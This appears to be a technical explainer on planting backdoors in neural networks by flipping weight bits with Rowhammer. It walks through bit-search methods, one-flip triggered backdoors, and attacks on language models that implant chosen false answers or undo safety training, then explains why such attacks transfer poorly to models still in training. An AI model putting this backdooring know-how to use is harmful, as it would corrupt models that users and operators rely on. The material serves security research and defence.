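# Why targeted bit-flip backdoor attacks struggle against a model still in training

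## What is a bit-flip backdoor?

A bit-flip backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network by changing a few of the bits that store its weights. A fault in the memory hardware turns a stored 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0, and the network then computes with the altered weight. The attacker does not change the training data or the program code. Researchers have published such attacks since 2019, mostly against fully trained image classifiers (networks that sort pictures into categories). A model still in training is a harder target because of how computers store weights and how training changes them.

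### Weights and the bits that store them

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. A modest image classifier has about ten million weights, and a large language model can have hundreds of billions. Training sets their values, which store everything the network has learnt.

Computers usually hold a weight during training as a floating-point number, which is scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign. A group of exponent bits gives the power of two, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, give the digits. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes the division of labour this way: exponent bits fix how large or small a value can be, and mantissa bits fix how finely the format can separate neighbouring values. Outside a few special cases such as zero, the stored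 number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa

The 32-bit format has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format from Google, keeps all 8 exponent bits and cuts the mantissa to 7. *ZipCCL* (Lin, Pan et al., 2026) calls bfloat16 the most common format for training large language models and lists Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral among the models that use it.

Take a 32-bit weight of 0.02. In binary scientific notation it is 1.28 × 2^−6, so the stored exponent is 121, or 01111001. A single flip can do any of the following:

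| Bit | Flip direction | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.02 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 to 1 | about 7 × 10^36 |
| Fourth-lowest exponent bit | 1 to 0 | about 0.00008 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 0.32 |
| Second-lowest exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 0.08 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 to 0 | 0.01 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0 to 1 | about 0.028 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 to 1 | about 0.020000001 |

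In the exponent rows, flipping the lowest bit doubles or halves the weight, the next bit multiplies or divides it by 4, the next by 16, then 256, and so on up to 2^128. Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVenom*, write the change as Δw = (S − 1) · w, where the scaling factor S depends only on the bit's position and the flip direction. Nearly all the weights in a typical network are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it almost always produces a huge number. Cai and colleagues found that such a flip can wreck training, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to flip a lower bit.

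In bfloat16 the sign and exponent rows are almost the same, because the exponent field is identical, but the mantissa is coarser. The nearest bfloat16 value to 0.02 is about 0.02002, and flipping its lowest mantissa bit changes it by 0.6%, compared with roughly one part in ten million in the 32-bit format.

Finished models often run on 8-bit integers instead, to save memory. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) attacked networks in this format. Each layer has a step size, equal to its largest weight divided by 127, and each weight is a whole number of steps between −128 and 127. The top bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. If a layer's largest weight is 0.508, the step is 0.004 and a weight of 0.02 becomes 5, or 00000101. Flipping the top bit turns 5 into −123, which is a weight of −0.492. Flipping the next bit gives 69, or 0.276, and flipping the lowest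 gives 4, or 0.016. A single flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps, about the size of the layer's largest weight, so it can't cause anything like the jump to 10^36. This fits the remark in *TBT* that earlier work had found such networks relatively robust to tampering with their weights.

### Backdoors and how researchers score them

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier output a label of the attacker's choosing. In the notation of *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a backdoored network f with weights w still gives an ordinary image x its correct label y, so f(x, w) = y. When the attacker adds the trigger δ, the network outputs the attacker's label t* whatever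 the image shows, so f(x + δ, w) = t*. NIST adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users will run into the behaviour by accident and grow suspicious.

Researchers score a backdoor with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the network still gets right. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) describes a successful attack as one with a high success rate and a clean accuracy close to the original model's. Neither number is enough by itself. For example, a network that labels every picture "bird" has a perfect attack success rate for that label, but its clean accuracy is 10% on a test with ten equally common categories, so its owner will notice the problem.

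A bit-flip backdoor can require changing only a tiny fraction of a model's bits. The Targeted Bit Trojan of Rakin and colleagues made a model assign 92% of test images to a chosen category by flipping 84 of its 88 million weight bits.

Before anyone tried bit flips, attackers could plant backdoors by adding doctored examples to the victim's training data or by publishing a backdoored model for others to download. Cai and colleagues point out that both methods fail against a victim who has checked the data and takes the model from a trustworthy source. A hardware fault bypasses both precautions because it occurs after the checks.

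### Rowhammer

Main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes every row of cells at regular intervals, typically every 64 milliseconds. Rowhammer flips bits in one row by repeatedly accessing the rows next to it. The electrical disturbance speeds up the leak, and some cells lose their value before the next refresh. Researchers first characterised the effect in 2014 and found that 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested were vulnerable, according to *RowHammer* (2016). This is a security problem because a program can change another program's data by accessing its own memory. The vulnerable cells differ from chip to chip, and a given cell usually flips in only one direction. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended the technique to the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI computation, and cut the accuracy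 of models there by up to 80%. That is sabotage, which is much cruder than a backdoor. Error-correcting memory was enough to stop the early attacks of this kind, according to *GPUThor* (2026), which targets processors that have it.

### How training changes the weights

Training repeats one short procedure, the training step, a very large number of times. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training language models, divides it into three parts. In the forward pass, a batch of examples runs through the network, and the training program computes a loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs were. The backward pass then works out the gradient, which states for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the weights, moves each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest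 version,

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of 0.5, the weight of 0.02 becomes 0.0195. Flipping its second-lowest exponent bit would have changed it by 120 times as much. Practical optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients. In large runs, they usually update 32-bit master weights, from which the program makes the bfloat16 working copies used for arithmetic.

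These small changes accumulate. According to Hugging Face, the first Llama model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments) in batches of about 4 million, or roughly 350,000 steps. An attacker who knew every weight exactly at one step would be slightly wrong about many of them at the next, and further off with each step after that.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a new task. It takes far less computation, so many organisations download a public model and only fine-tune it. For an image classifier, this typically means replacing the last layer with a new one that matches the new categories, then training either all the layers or just the last few. In both phases, the training program saves checkpoints at intervals so that the run can resume after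 a crash. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights on disk, usually with the optimiser's running averages. Developers deploy the weights from the final checkpoint.

### Choosing, flipping and keeping

A bit-flip backdoor needs solutions to three separate problems: choosing the bits, flipping them, and keeping the effect.

Choosing which bits to flip is hard because most flips are useless to the attacker. A flip low in the mantissa has no measurable effect, and a flip at the top of the exponent ruins the model. Among tens of millions of bits, there may be a few dozen that together make the model assign the target label to inputs containing the trigger and leave its other behaviour nearly intact. Attackers look for them with an optimisation called a bit search, which they run on their own copy of the model. The search depends on the weights' current values, because flipping the second-lowest exponent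 bit quadruples a weight if the bit is 0 and quarters it if the bit is 1. The standard assumption is therefore a white-box attacker, who knows the exact weights. NIST uses the term for someone who also knows the training data and settings, but Rakin and colleagues needed only the model itself and a small sample of test images. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, for instance the architecture (the arrangement of the layers) but not the weights.

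A list of ideal bits is useful only if the attacker can flip them in memory. Rakin and colleagues assumed that Rowhammer could flip any single bit an attacker picked. Roy and colleagues dispute this, citing a measurement in which only 0.05% of memory cells were vulnerable. At that rate, a given bit has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of landing on a cell that flips at all, and the cell must also flip in the right direction. Hammering also flips cells the attacker didn't target, and one stray flip in an exponent can swamp the planned effect. This is a serious objection to any method that needs dozens of exact flips, and later attacks address it by using fewer flips or by designing the backdoor around the faults that a particular chip produces.

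How long a bit flip's effect lasts depends on whether the model is still training. In a deployed model the weights stay fixed, so a flip lasts for as long as the altered copy stays in memory. During training the optimiser keeps adjusting the weights after the flip, and none of the victim's clean examples reinforce the backdoor. Networks tend to lose what they learnt earlier when they train on something else, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and Cai and colleagues expect it to weaken a planted behaviour too.

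### Why attack during training at all?

A deployed model looks like the easier target in every other respect, but a backdoor flipped into it does not last. The flip changes only the weights in working memory, so when the operator restarts the service or copies the model to another machine, the clean weights load from disk and the backdoor is gone. Cai and colleagues give this as their motive for attacking during fine-tuning. If training absorbs the change and the behaviour is still present when the program saves the final checkpoint, the backdoor is saved in the model file and persists through restarts and copying.

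Detecting a flip may also be harder during training. The operator of a deployed model can compare the weights in memory with the file on disk, bit for bit, but a model still in training has no such reference copy, since its weights are supposed to differ from those in the last checkpoint. However, the attacker runs an extra risk, because the flip is lost if the run crashes and resumes from a checkpoint saved before it.

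Some attackers may prefer a backdoor that disappears when the model is restarted. Roy and colleagues consider it an advantage that tampering with a deployed model happens too late to be caught by inspecting the training data or the finished file, and leaves no forensic trace. They have in mind services that load a model once and answer requests for a long time, where a flip in memory can do plenty of harm before the next restart. Wang and colleagues, writing in November 2026, also attack finished models, which are publicly available, so the attacker can study every weight in advance. Someone who attacks during training can't do this, because the attacker has never seen the weights in the victim's memory and the next training step will change them again.

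## How do attacks on finished models choose their bits?

An attacker with a copy of a finished model can test a bit flip in advance by changing that bit in the copy, running some inputs and checking the outputs. Trying every bit this way would take far too long. ResNet-18, a small image classifier used in most of this research, has about 90 million weight bits in its 8-bit version, and each trial means running a batch of images through the whole network. If an attack needs several flips to work together, there are far more combinations to try. Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts, most of which use the gradient.

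### Searching for damage

The procedure that most later work builds on is progressive bit search, which Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, designed for sabotage. They wanted to ruin a network with as few flips as possible. They chose 8-bit networks because ordinary floating-point ones need no search at all: flipping the top exponent bit of a single random weight was enough to break ResNet-18. In the 8-bit version, 100 random flips cost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The search runs as follows:

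1. Pass a batch of sample images forward and backward through the copy, to get the gradient of the loss for every weight bit.
2. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient.
3. Flip that bit, measure the loss on the same images, and flip it back.
4. Compare the results across layers and keep the one flip that raised the loss most.
5. Repeat from the altered network until the accuracy is low enough.

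Although a bit can only be 0 or 1, it can be given a gradient. In the 8-bit format, this is the weight's gradient times the layer's step size times the bit's place value. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.02 is stored as 00000101 with a step of 0.004. Flipping the top bit would change the weight by −0.512, and flipping the second-highest bit would change it by +0.256. An attacker trying to raise the loss would choose the second-highest bit if the loss rises as the weight rises, and the top bit if the loss rises as the weight falls.

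The fifth step matters because every flip changes the gradients of the other bits. The search therefore chooses each bit to work with the flips already made. When no single flip raises the loss, the search tries combinations of two or more, as *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) explains.

Flipping 13 of ResNet-18's 93 million bits cut its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing. The larger ResNet-50 needed only 11 flips. The attacker needed 256 sample images but no labels, because the search treats the clean network's outputs as the right answers and looks for flips that push the outputs away from them. Rakin and colleagues suggest that so few flips suffice because an error in an early layer grows as it passes through the later ones. In another network, VGG-16, 20 flips in the first layer cut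 accuracy to 10%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%.

All of this assumed that the attacker could flip any bit. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, USENIX Security 2020) dropped that assumption and carried out the attack on a real machine. Its search tests several candidate bits from each layer and ranks them by how much accuracy flipping them would destroy. It then goes down the ranking and checks each bit against a map of the machine's vulnerable memory cells, skipping the bit if no cell has the right position and flip direction. Between 2 and 24 flips reduced 12 networks, including two that recognise spoken commands, to about chance accuracy.

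The check can determine whether an attack succeeds. Without the hardware limits, 20 flips would have been enough to ruin ResNet-20, a small network. When Yao and colleagues kept only a thousandth of the vulnerable cells on their map, to imitate a sturdier memory chip, the attack on ResNet-20 failed. Larger networks were easier to attack under these conditions because they occupy more memory, which gives the attacker more places to look for a match.

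DeepHammer destroys the network's accuracy on every kind of input and has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor attack. One of its experiments came a little closer to controlling the outcome. When all the sample images came from one category, 18 flips made the network put 99.63% of all test images in that category. That is still sabotage, like the earlier example of a network that labels every picture "bird".

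### Scoring a flip

The rankings in these searches rest on an approximation from calculus. If a flip changes a weight by Δw, then

change in loss ≈ gradient × Δw

A flip scores highly only if the weight's gradient and the change in the weight, Δw, are both large. In the 8-bit format, the gradient for a bit already includes both factors. In floating point, the attacker has to calculate Δw for each bit separately, because flipping the same bit position can change one weight slightly and another enormously.

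Both factors depend on the current values of the weights. Consider a network with two weights that multiplies its input by each in turn. If the input is 1 and the weights are 2 and 0.126, the output is 0.252. Suppose the right answer is −1 and the loss is half the squared error. The table shows one candidate flip, in the second-lowest exponent bit of the second weight, before and after a single training step with a learning rate of 0.001.

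| | Before the training step | After the training step |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 2 | 1.9998 |
| Second weight | 0.126 | 0.1235 |
| Stored exponent of the second weight | 01111100 | 01111011 |
| Flip direction needed | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0 |
| Second weight after the flip | 0.504 | 0.031 |
| Δw | +0.378 | −0.093 |
| Gradient for the second weight | 2.504 | 2.494 |
| Score (gradient × Δw) | +0.95 | −0.23 |
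| True change in loss | +1.23 | −0.21 |

Training changed the second weight by 2%, and the flip that had been most damaging would now improve the network. The weight crossed 0.125, a power of two, so its stored exponent changed and the targeted bit went from 0 to 1. A given memory cell usually flips in only one direction, so a cell that could flip this bit before the training step can no longer do so. I chose a weight close to the boundary so that one step would cross it.

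 Most weights lie further from a power of two and need many more steps to cross one.

The gradient barely changed in this example, but it also depends on the current weights, including those in other layers. If the first weight were 1 instead of 2, the gradient for the second would be 1.126, less than half as large. In a real network, each gradient depends on millions of other weights.

The last two rows of the table show a further limit. The score is a straight-line estimate of the change in loss, so it is accurate only for small changes. Before the training step, it underestimated the damage by almost a quarter. The searches therefore use it only to shortlist bits, then flip each candidate in the copy and measure the real effect.

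### From damage to a backdoor

A backdoor search must achieve both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. The attacker therefore needs a trigger as well as a list of bits, and the two have to work together.

The Targeted Bit Trojan starts with the network's last layer, where each category has its own row of weights, one for each neuron in the layer before. Rakin and colleagues find the weights with the largest gradients in the target category's row, which lead back to the neurons with the most influence on that category. They then generate the trigger, a square patch covering about a tenth of the picture, by holding the network fixed and adjusting the patch's pixels until it drives those neurons to a high value.

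The bits come last. Working on the copy, Rakin and colleagues retrain only the chosen last-layer weights, with a loss that combines the two demands:

loss = error on clean images + error on triggered images labelled as the target

The attackers then compare the retrained weights with the originals, bit by bit, and list every bit that differs as one to flip. The search therefore consists mostly of ordinary training. The attackers decide in advance how many weights to change but have little control over how many bits they must flip to do so.

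The attack that reached 92% success with 84 flips changed 24 weights. It also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, from 91.9% to 82.3%, a drop that an attentive owner could notice. Changing 97 weights kept clean accuracy at 89.1% and raised the success rate to 93.2%, but required 413 flips. With about 150 weights changed, the success rate ranged from 81% to 99% depending on the target category.

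### Getting down to one flip

Hundreds of exact flips are hard to produce in real memory, so *ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) aims to reduce the number by choosing one weight at a time. It too starts with influential neurons and a trigger that excites them, but it also trains the trigger to push the unaltered network towards the target category. Before any bit was flipped, the trigger had a success rate of 51% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 85% for VGG-16.

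Chen and colleagues pick a weight using a version of the gradient-times-change score. They consider only weights whose increase would help the attack, and multiply the size of each weight's gradient by the distance between its current value and the largest value in its layer. For the highest-scoring weight, they try 20 values spread across the layer's range and keep the one that best balances the backdoor against clean accuracy. The attack flips the bits that differ between the old and new values. They then recalculate and move to another weight, repeating until the success rate passes a set threshold.

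ProFlip needed 12 flips on ResNet-18, compared with 413 for the Targeted Bit Trojan. Its success rate was 97.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.3%. The advantage was larger on a set of house-number photographs, where ProFlip reached 94.5% with 20 flips and the Targeted Bit Trojan reached 73.8% with 565. Part of the gain came from searching beyond the last layer, since the most useful values to change in VGG-16 were in an earlier layer.

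Twelve flips may still be harder to produce than they sound, because they all fell in two 8-bit weights, five in one and seven in the other. The attacker would need memory in which nearly every cell of a particular byte can be flipped in the required direction.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, avoid this problem with OneFlip, which changes a single bit of a full-precision (32-bit) network. They choose the weight first and then build a trigger to suit it, which reverses the usual order.

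A neuron adds its output times the connecting weight to a category's score. OneFlip flips one bit to raise a weight moderately and uses a trigger to raise the neuron's output. Making the weight huge could also force the target category, but that means flipping the top exponent bit, which damages the network's ordinary behaviour. In Li and colleagues' illustration, the flip changes a weight from 0.75 to 1.5 and the trigger raises the neuron's output from 0.1 to 10, so the connection adds 15 to the target category's score. The same neuron feeds the other categories through smaller weights, so the target category gets the highest score.

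A suitable weight must be positive, with a top exponent bit of 0 and exactly one 0 among the other seven exponent bits. Flipping that 0 gives the exponent 01111111, which always puts the weight between 1 and 2. Of the 5,120 last-layer weights in the CIFAR-10 network, 789 fit this pattern. Li and colleagues test each flip on sample images and discard any weight whose flip lowers accuracy by more than 0.1%. They then optimise a trigger for each remaining neuron and keep the pairs that work.

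Choosing the weight requires no gradient, although optimising the trigger does. The choice still depends on exact weight values. In the two-weight network above, the second weight would not have qualified before the training step, because its exponent, 01111100, has two zeros after the first bit. It would have qualified after the step, when its exponent was 01111011, which has only one.

Across four image collections, OneFlip had an average success rate of 99.6% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.06%. When Li and colleagues tested its two parts separately on CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded 14% of the time and the flip 10%, which is chance level. Together they succeeded 99.96% of the time. These results show the flip's effect more clearly than ProFlip's, where the trigger alone accounted for half the success. When Li and colleagues adapted the Targeted Bit Trojan to the same 32-bit network, it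 needed about 2,050 flips, because retraining changes many more bits in the larger number format.

Li, Luo and Zeng (2025) do the same for 8-bit networks in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, reporting an average success rate of 98.9% from a single flip, with no average loss of clean accuracy. The number of flips is therefore no longer the main obstacle for image classifiers. Attackers still need to know the weights, and the OneFlip team judged the practical risk low partly because many companies keep their models confidential.

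### How far the method has reached language models

Language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights as these classifiers. That redundancy does not protect them from attacks that only aim to damage the model, though researchers once expected it would. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) ruined models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters by flipping one bit in each.

They score each weight by multiplying the size of its gradient by the largest change that a single bit flip can make without taking the weight outside its layer's normal range. Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1 and one of them is 0.5. In the 16-bit format of their example, flipping the top exponent bit would give 32,768, so the search excludes that flip. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, which is the largest change allowed. The limit prevents extreme values from crashing the program and makes the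 altered weight harder to spot.

Scoring all 14.8 billion weights of the largest model, Qwen3-14B, would be too slow. Guo and colleagues instead sorted each layer's weights by gradient and stopped scoring once even the largest possible change to the next weight could not put it among the best 100. That left 15,569 scores to calculate. They then tested the best candidates by flipping them.

Flipping one bit cut Qwen3-14B's score from 77% to zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Guessing would score 25%, so a zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. All seven models tested in bfloat16 failed after one flip. When only 8-bit weights could be changed, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests. The altered weight may look normal, but users would notice the failure immediately.

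*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes an attack on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks, called experts, and small router layers that send each token to a few of them. Flipping bits in the routers makes the model keep generating text until it reaches its token limit. Another attack, PrisonBreak, undoes safety training. It needed fewer than 25 flips to make models produce harmful content, according to *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026).

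TFL aims to make a model give wrong answers that the attacker has chosen. The attacker writes questions paired with false answers, plus related questions that the model should still answer correctly. The search computes a loss that falls as the false keywords become more likely, and uses the score from SBFA to select 100 candidate flips. It then ranks the candidates by how much they help the false answers and how much they harm performance on unrelated text. It adds the best flip to the list and repeats the process from the altered model. In one example, the model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States and answers other questions normally. Guo and colleagues report success with fewer than 50 flips and much less harm to unrelated answers than in earlier attacks.

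This is closer to a backdoor, since most users would never see the altered behaviour. But the attacker has to choose the questions and answers in advance, and no trigger produces the behaviour on other prompts. SBFA and the mixture-of-experts attack have no trigger either. The SBFA tests used only publicly downloadable models, so the researchers had every weight and could calculate gradients on their own machines.

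### What the attacker has to know

The sample data is the easiest requirement to meet, since a few hundred ordinary images or questions are enough and none of these attacks needs the victim's training set. The need for the weights is harder to meet. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), which tries to do without them, notes that the usual way of choosing a bit requires gradients at the true parameter values. An attacker can calculate those gradients from the weights and some sample data, but using an outdated or approximate copy of the weights introduces some error.

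Most of the methods rely on the assumption that any bit can flip, which Roy and colleagues dispute. DeepHammer is the only one in the table that checks flip direction during the search.

| Method | Exact weights | Gradients | Sample data | Bit position and flip direction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search | Yes | For every weight bit | 128 or 256 images, without labels | Taken from the weights; assumes any bit can flip | Damage |
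| DeepHammer | Yes | For every weight bit | A batch of test images | Both must match a known vulnerable cell | Damage |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | Yes | For last-layer weights and the trigger | 128 images for CIFAR-10 | Taken from the weights; assumes any bit can flip | Triggered backdoor |
| ProFlip | Yes | For the weights and the trigger | 256 images | Taken from the weights; attacker also knows the memory layout | Triggered backdoor |
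| OneFlip | Yes, above all the exponent bits | For the trigger only | 1,024 images | One exponent bit, always 0 to 1; attacker matches it to a vulnerable cell afterwards | Triggered backdoor |
| SBFA | Yes | For every weight | 200 examples for gradients, 100 for testing | Taken from the weights; assumes the bit can flip | Damage |
| TFL | Yes | For weights in selected layers | Chosen questions with false answers, plus unrelated text | Taken from the weights; assumes the bits can flip | Chosen wrong answers |

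## Do bits chosen on one copy still work on a model being trained?

Every backdoor method in the table above requires the victim's exact weights. An attacker who lacks them can run the bit search on a substitute model, then flip the same bits in the victim's memory. Cai and colleagues tried this with the Targeted Bit Trojan and ProFlip, and neither backdoor transferred to the victim model.

### The transfer test

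The substitute and the victim's model started from the same public image classifier, trained on ImageNet. Each then got a new last layer with random starting weights and was fine-tuned separately on the same task. The attacker had about 5% of the victim's training images and used a learning rate of 0.00005, while the victim used 0.00002.

Cai and colleagues ran each bit search on a snapshot of the substitute, whose weights the attacker knew exactly. They flipped the chosen bits in the victim's model only at the end of its fine-tuning, so that later training would have little chance to weaken the backdoor. They ran each attack ten times on two image classifiers, ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and a vision transformer with CIFAR-100 (a hundred categories).

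| Method | Victim's model | Attack success rate on the substitute | On the victim, trigger alone | On the victim, trigger and flips | Intended flips that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Bit Trojan | ResNet-18 | 98.0% | 51.1% | 48.3% | 51.1% |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | Vision transformer | 93.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 51.8% |
| ProFlip | ResNet-18 | 95.5% | 44.6% | 57.6% | 53.0% |
| ProFlip | Vision transformer | 94.1% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 60.4% |

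On the vision transformer, both attacks ended close to the 1% expected from guessing. On ResNet-18 they appeared to partly succeed, but most of that success came from the trigger, which achieved about as much with no flips. The Targeted Bit Trojan's flips slightly lowered the average success rate and made it vary more between runs, with a standard deviation of 20.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 without the flips. The flips evidently affected the victim's model, but in ways the attacker could not predict.

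Cai and colleagues call the influence of the flips trivial. That may slightly understate the effect of ProFlip, whose flips added 13 points on ResNet-18, but the standard deviation was 12 points, so the gain is uncertain. In any case, 57.6% is far below 95.5%.

These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the architecture, the starting weights and the task. Someone attacking a company that trains its own model from scratch might know none of these. But the test covered only two networks, and it used methods designed for 8-bit weights on floating-point weights, which have many more bits to get right.

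The attacks could fail if a bit in the victim's model doesn't hold the value the attacker expects, so there is nothing to flip. They could also fail if the flip succeeds but doesn't produce the backdoor, because the rest of the network differs from the attacker's copy.

### Bits that already hold the wrong value

A bit search specifies each bit's position and the direction of its flip. If the plan is to turn a 0 into a 1 and the victim's bit is already 1, the flip can't happen.

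A bit that already has the attacker's target value doesn't help the attack, because the backdoor depends on the change in the weight. Suppose the substitute has a weight of 0.02, and the attacker plans to raise it to 0.08 by flipping the second-lowest exponent bit from 0 to 1. If the same weight is 0.05 in the victim's model, that bit is already 1, so the weight stays at 0.05 instead of increasing fourfold.

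A single flip would work about half the time, but the more flips an attack needs, the less likely they are all to succeed. The Targeted Bit Trojan's best-known result used 84 flips. If each of those bits independently had a 51% chance of being flippable, about 43 flips would succeed on average, and the chance of all 84 succeeding would be about 3 in 10^25. ProFlip's 12 flips, at 53% each, would all succeed about once in 2,000 attempts.

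A rate near 51% is roughly what an attacker would get by guessing the value of each bit. Cai and colleagues' comparison of both networks' 32-bit weights before and after fine-tuning suggests why. They counted how often each bit position had changed.

| Bits | What fine-tuning did to them | What a flip does to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 mantissa bits | About half changed | Changes it by at most half |
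| Three lowest exponent bits | A 0 rarely became a 1 | From 0 to 1, multiplies it by 2, 4 or 16 |
| Fourth-lowest exponent bit | A 1 rarely became a 0 | From 1 to 0, divides it by 256 |
| Top exponent bit | A 0 rarely became a 1 | From 0 to 1, makes it enormous and breaks training |
| Sign bit | Rarely changed | Reverses its sign |

The difference between mantissa and exponent follows from the number format. A weight of 0.02 keeps the same exponent as long as it stays between 0.0156 and 0.0313. At the victim's learning rate, it would take about 220 typical steps, all downward, to push the weight below the lower limit. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the weight by about 2 × 10^−9. A typical step is about 10,000 times larger, so that bit is effectively random after one step.

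When the Targeted Bit Trojan and ProFlip change a 32-bit weight, most of the bits they have to flip are in the mantissa, where the substitute model's bits barely predict the victim's. This probably explains most of their failed flips. Cai and colleagues' attack avoids the problem by using only the three lowest exponent bits, and nearly 100% of its flips succeeded.

### Flips that take but have no effect

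Even if the attacker flips the intended bit, the flip can weaken the backdoor if the weight has the opposite sign in the victim's model. For example, the weight connecting a certain neuron to the category "bird" might be 0.02 in the substitute and −0.02 in the victim's model. These numbers differ only in the sign bit, so an exponent flip that quadruples one also quadruples the other. If the trigger drives the neuron's output to 10, the flip adds 0.6 to the score for "bird" in the substitute but subtracts 0.6 from it in the victim's model.

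This is most likely to happen in the last layer. The two models in the transfer test started with identical weights except in that layer, where each had different random values. The Targeted Bit Trojan depends on the last layer for both its trigger and its flips. ProFlip can change weights in earlier layers, but it scores each change by its effect on the final output, which also depends on the last layer.

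An attacker can't fully rely on the earlier layers either. Cai and colleagues noticed that the neurons most characteristic of a category sometimes differed between fine-tuned versions of a model, so a trigger built around one version's neurons may activate less important neurons in the next version.

Missing flips and ineffective flips occurred together in the transfer test, so it does not show how much each contributed to the failure. ProFlip's result on the vision transformer suggests that missing flips were not the whole problem. About 60% of its flips were made, yet they raised the success rate by only 0.4 points.

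A copy stolen from the victim's own training run would be a much better guide than a separately fine-tuned substitute. Its last layer would be the victim's last layer from some steps earlier, so most of the signs and exponents should match. Its value to an attacker depends on how quickly training makes the copy outdated.

### Do weights really change at every step?

During training, the 32-bit master weights change at every step, but the bfloat16 working copies change much less often.

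Near 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit values are about 1.9 × 10^−9 apart, while bfloat16 values are about 1.2 × 10^−4 apart. An update of 10^−5 is more than 5,000 times the spacing in the 32-bit master weight, so it always changes that weight. But it is only about a twelfth of the spacing in the bfloat16 working copy, which changes only if the update moves the master weight past the midpoint between two bfloat16 values. That happens about one time in twelve.

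A master weight of exactly 0.02 has a bfloat16 copy of about 0.02002. If training lowers the master weight by 10^−5 at every step, the copy stays the same for four steps. At the fifth, the master weight reaches 0.01995 and the copy drops to about 0.01990. Each update is too small to change the copy by itself, but the master weight adds them up until the total is large enough to change it.

The size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate. Most large runs use a variant of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size. Each step therefore moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, or less if its gradient keeps changing sign. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts typical learning rates at around 10^−4 for pretraining and 10^−6 for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce more of the kinds of answers that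 score highly. By the same arithmetic, an update of 10^−6 changes the bfloat16 copy of a weight near 0.02 only about 0.8% of the time.

Measurements support this. Most come from engineers who want to reduce network traffic. Reinforcement learning often uses separate machines to generate the answers, and those machines need the new weights after each step, so there is little to send if few weights have changed.

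In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for 400 steps. On average, about 99% of the bfloat16 weights were identical from one step to the next, even though about 99% of the gradients were nonzero. More than 98% of the weights were still identical after eight steps. The median weight magnitude in these models was between about 0.01 and 0.018, so the example of 0.02 is reasonably typical.

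In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 0.6% to 1.2% of weights changed per step in six other models, averaged over the first five steps of training. Ruan and colleagues reported 1% to 3%, including 1.85% for a model with 72 billion parameters. In their longer runs, the share soon fell below 1% and stayed there for 800 steps.

Developers cannot easily raise these rates. Miahi and Belilovsky found that reinforcement learning became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10^−6, so few weights visibly change at the rates that work.

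Pretraining changes more weights per step. In *BitSnap*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, at training steps 500 and 501 and found that 15% of its 16-bit weights differed. This is one pair of steps in one old model, so it is only a rough guide to today's large runs. For supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, we can estimate the share from the spacing between adjacent 16-bit values. At a learning rate of 2 × 10^−5, at most about a sixth of the weights near 0.02 would change in a step.

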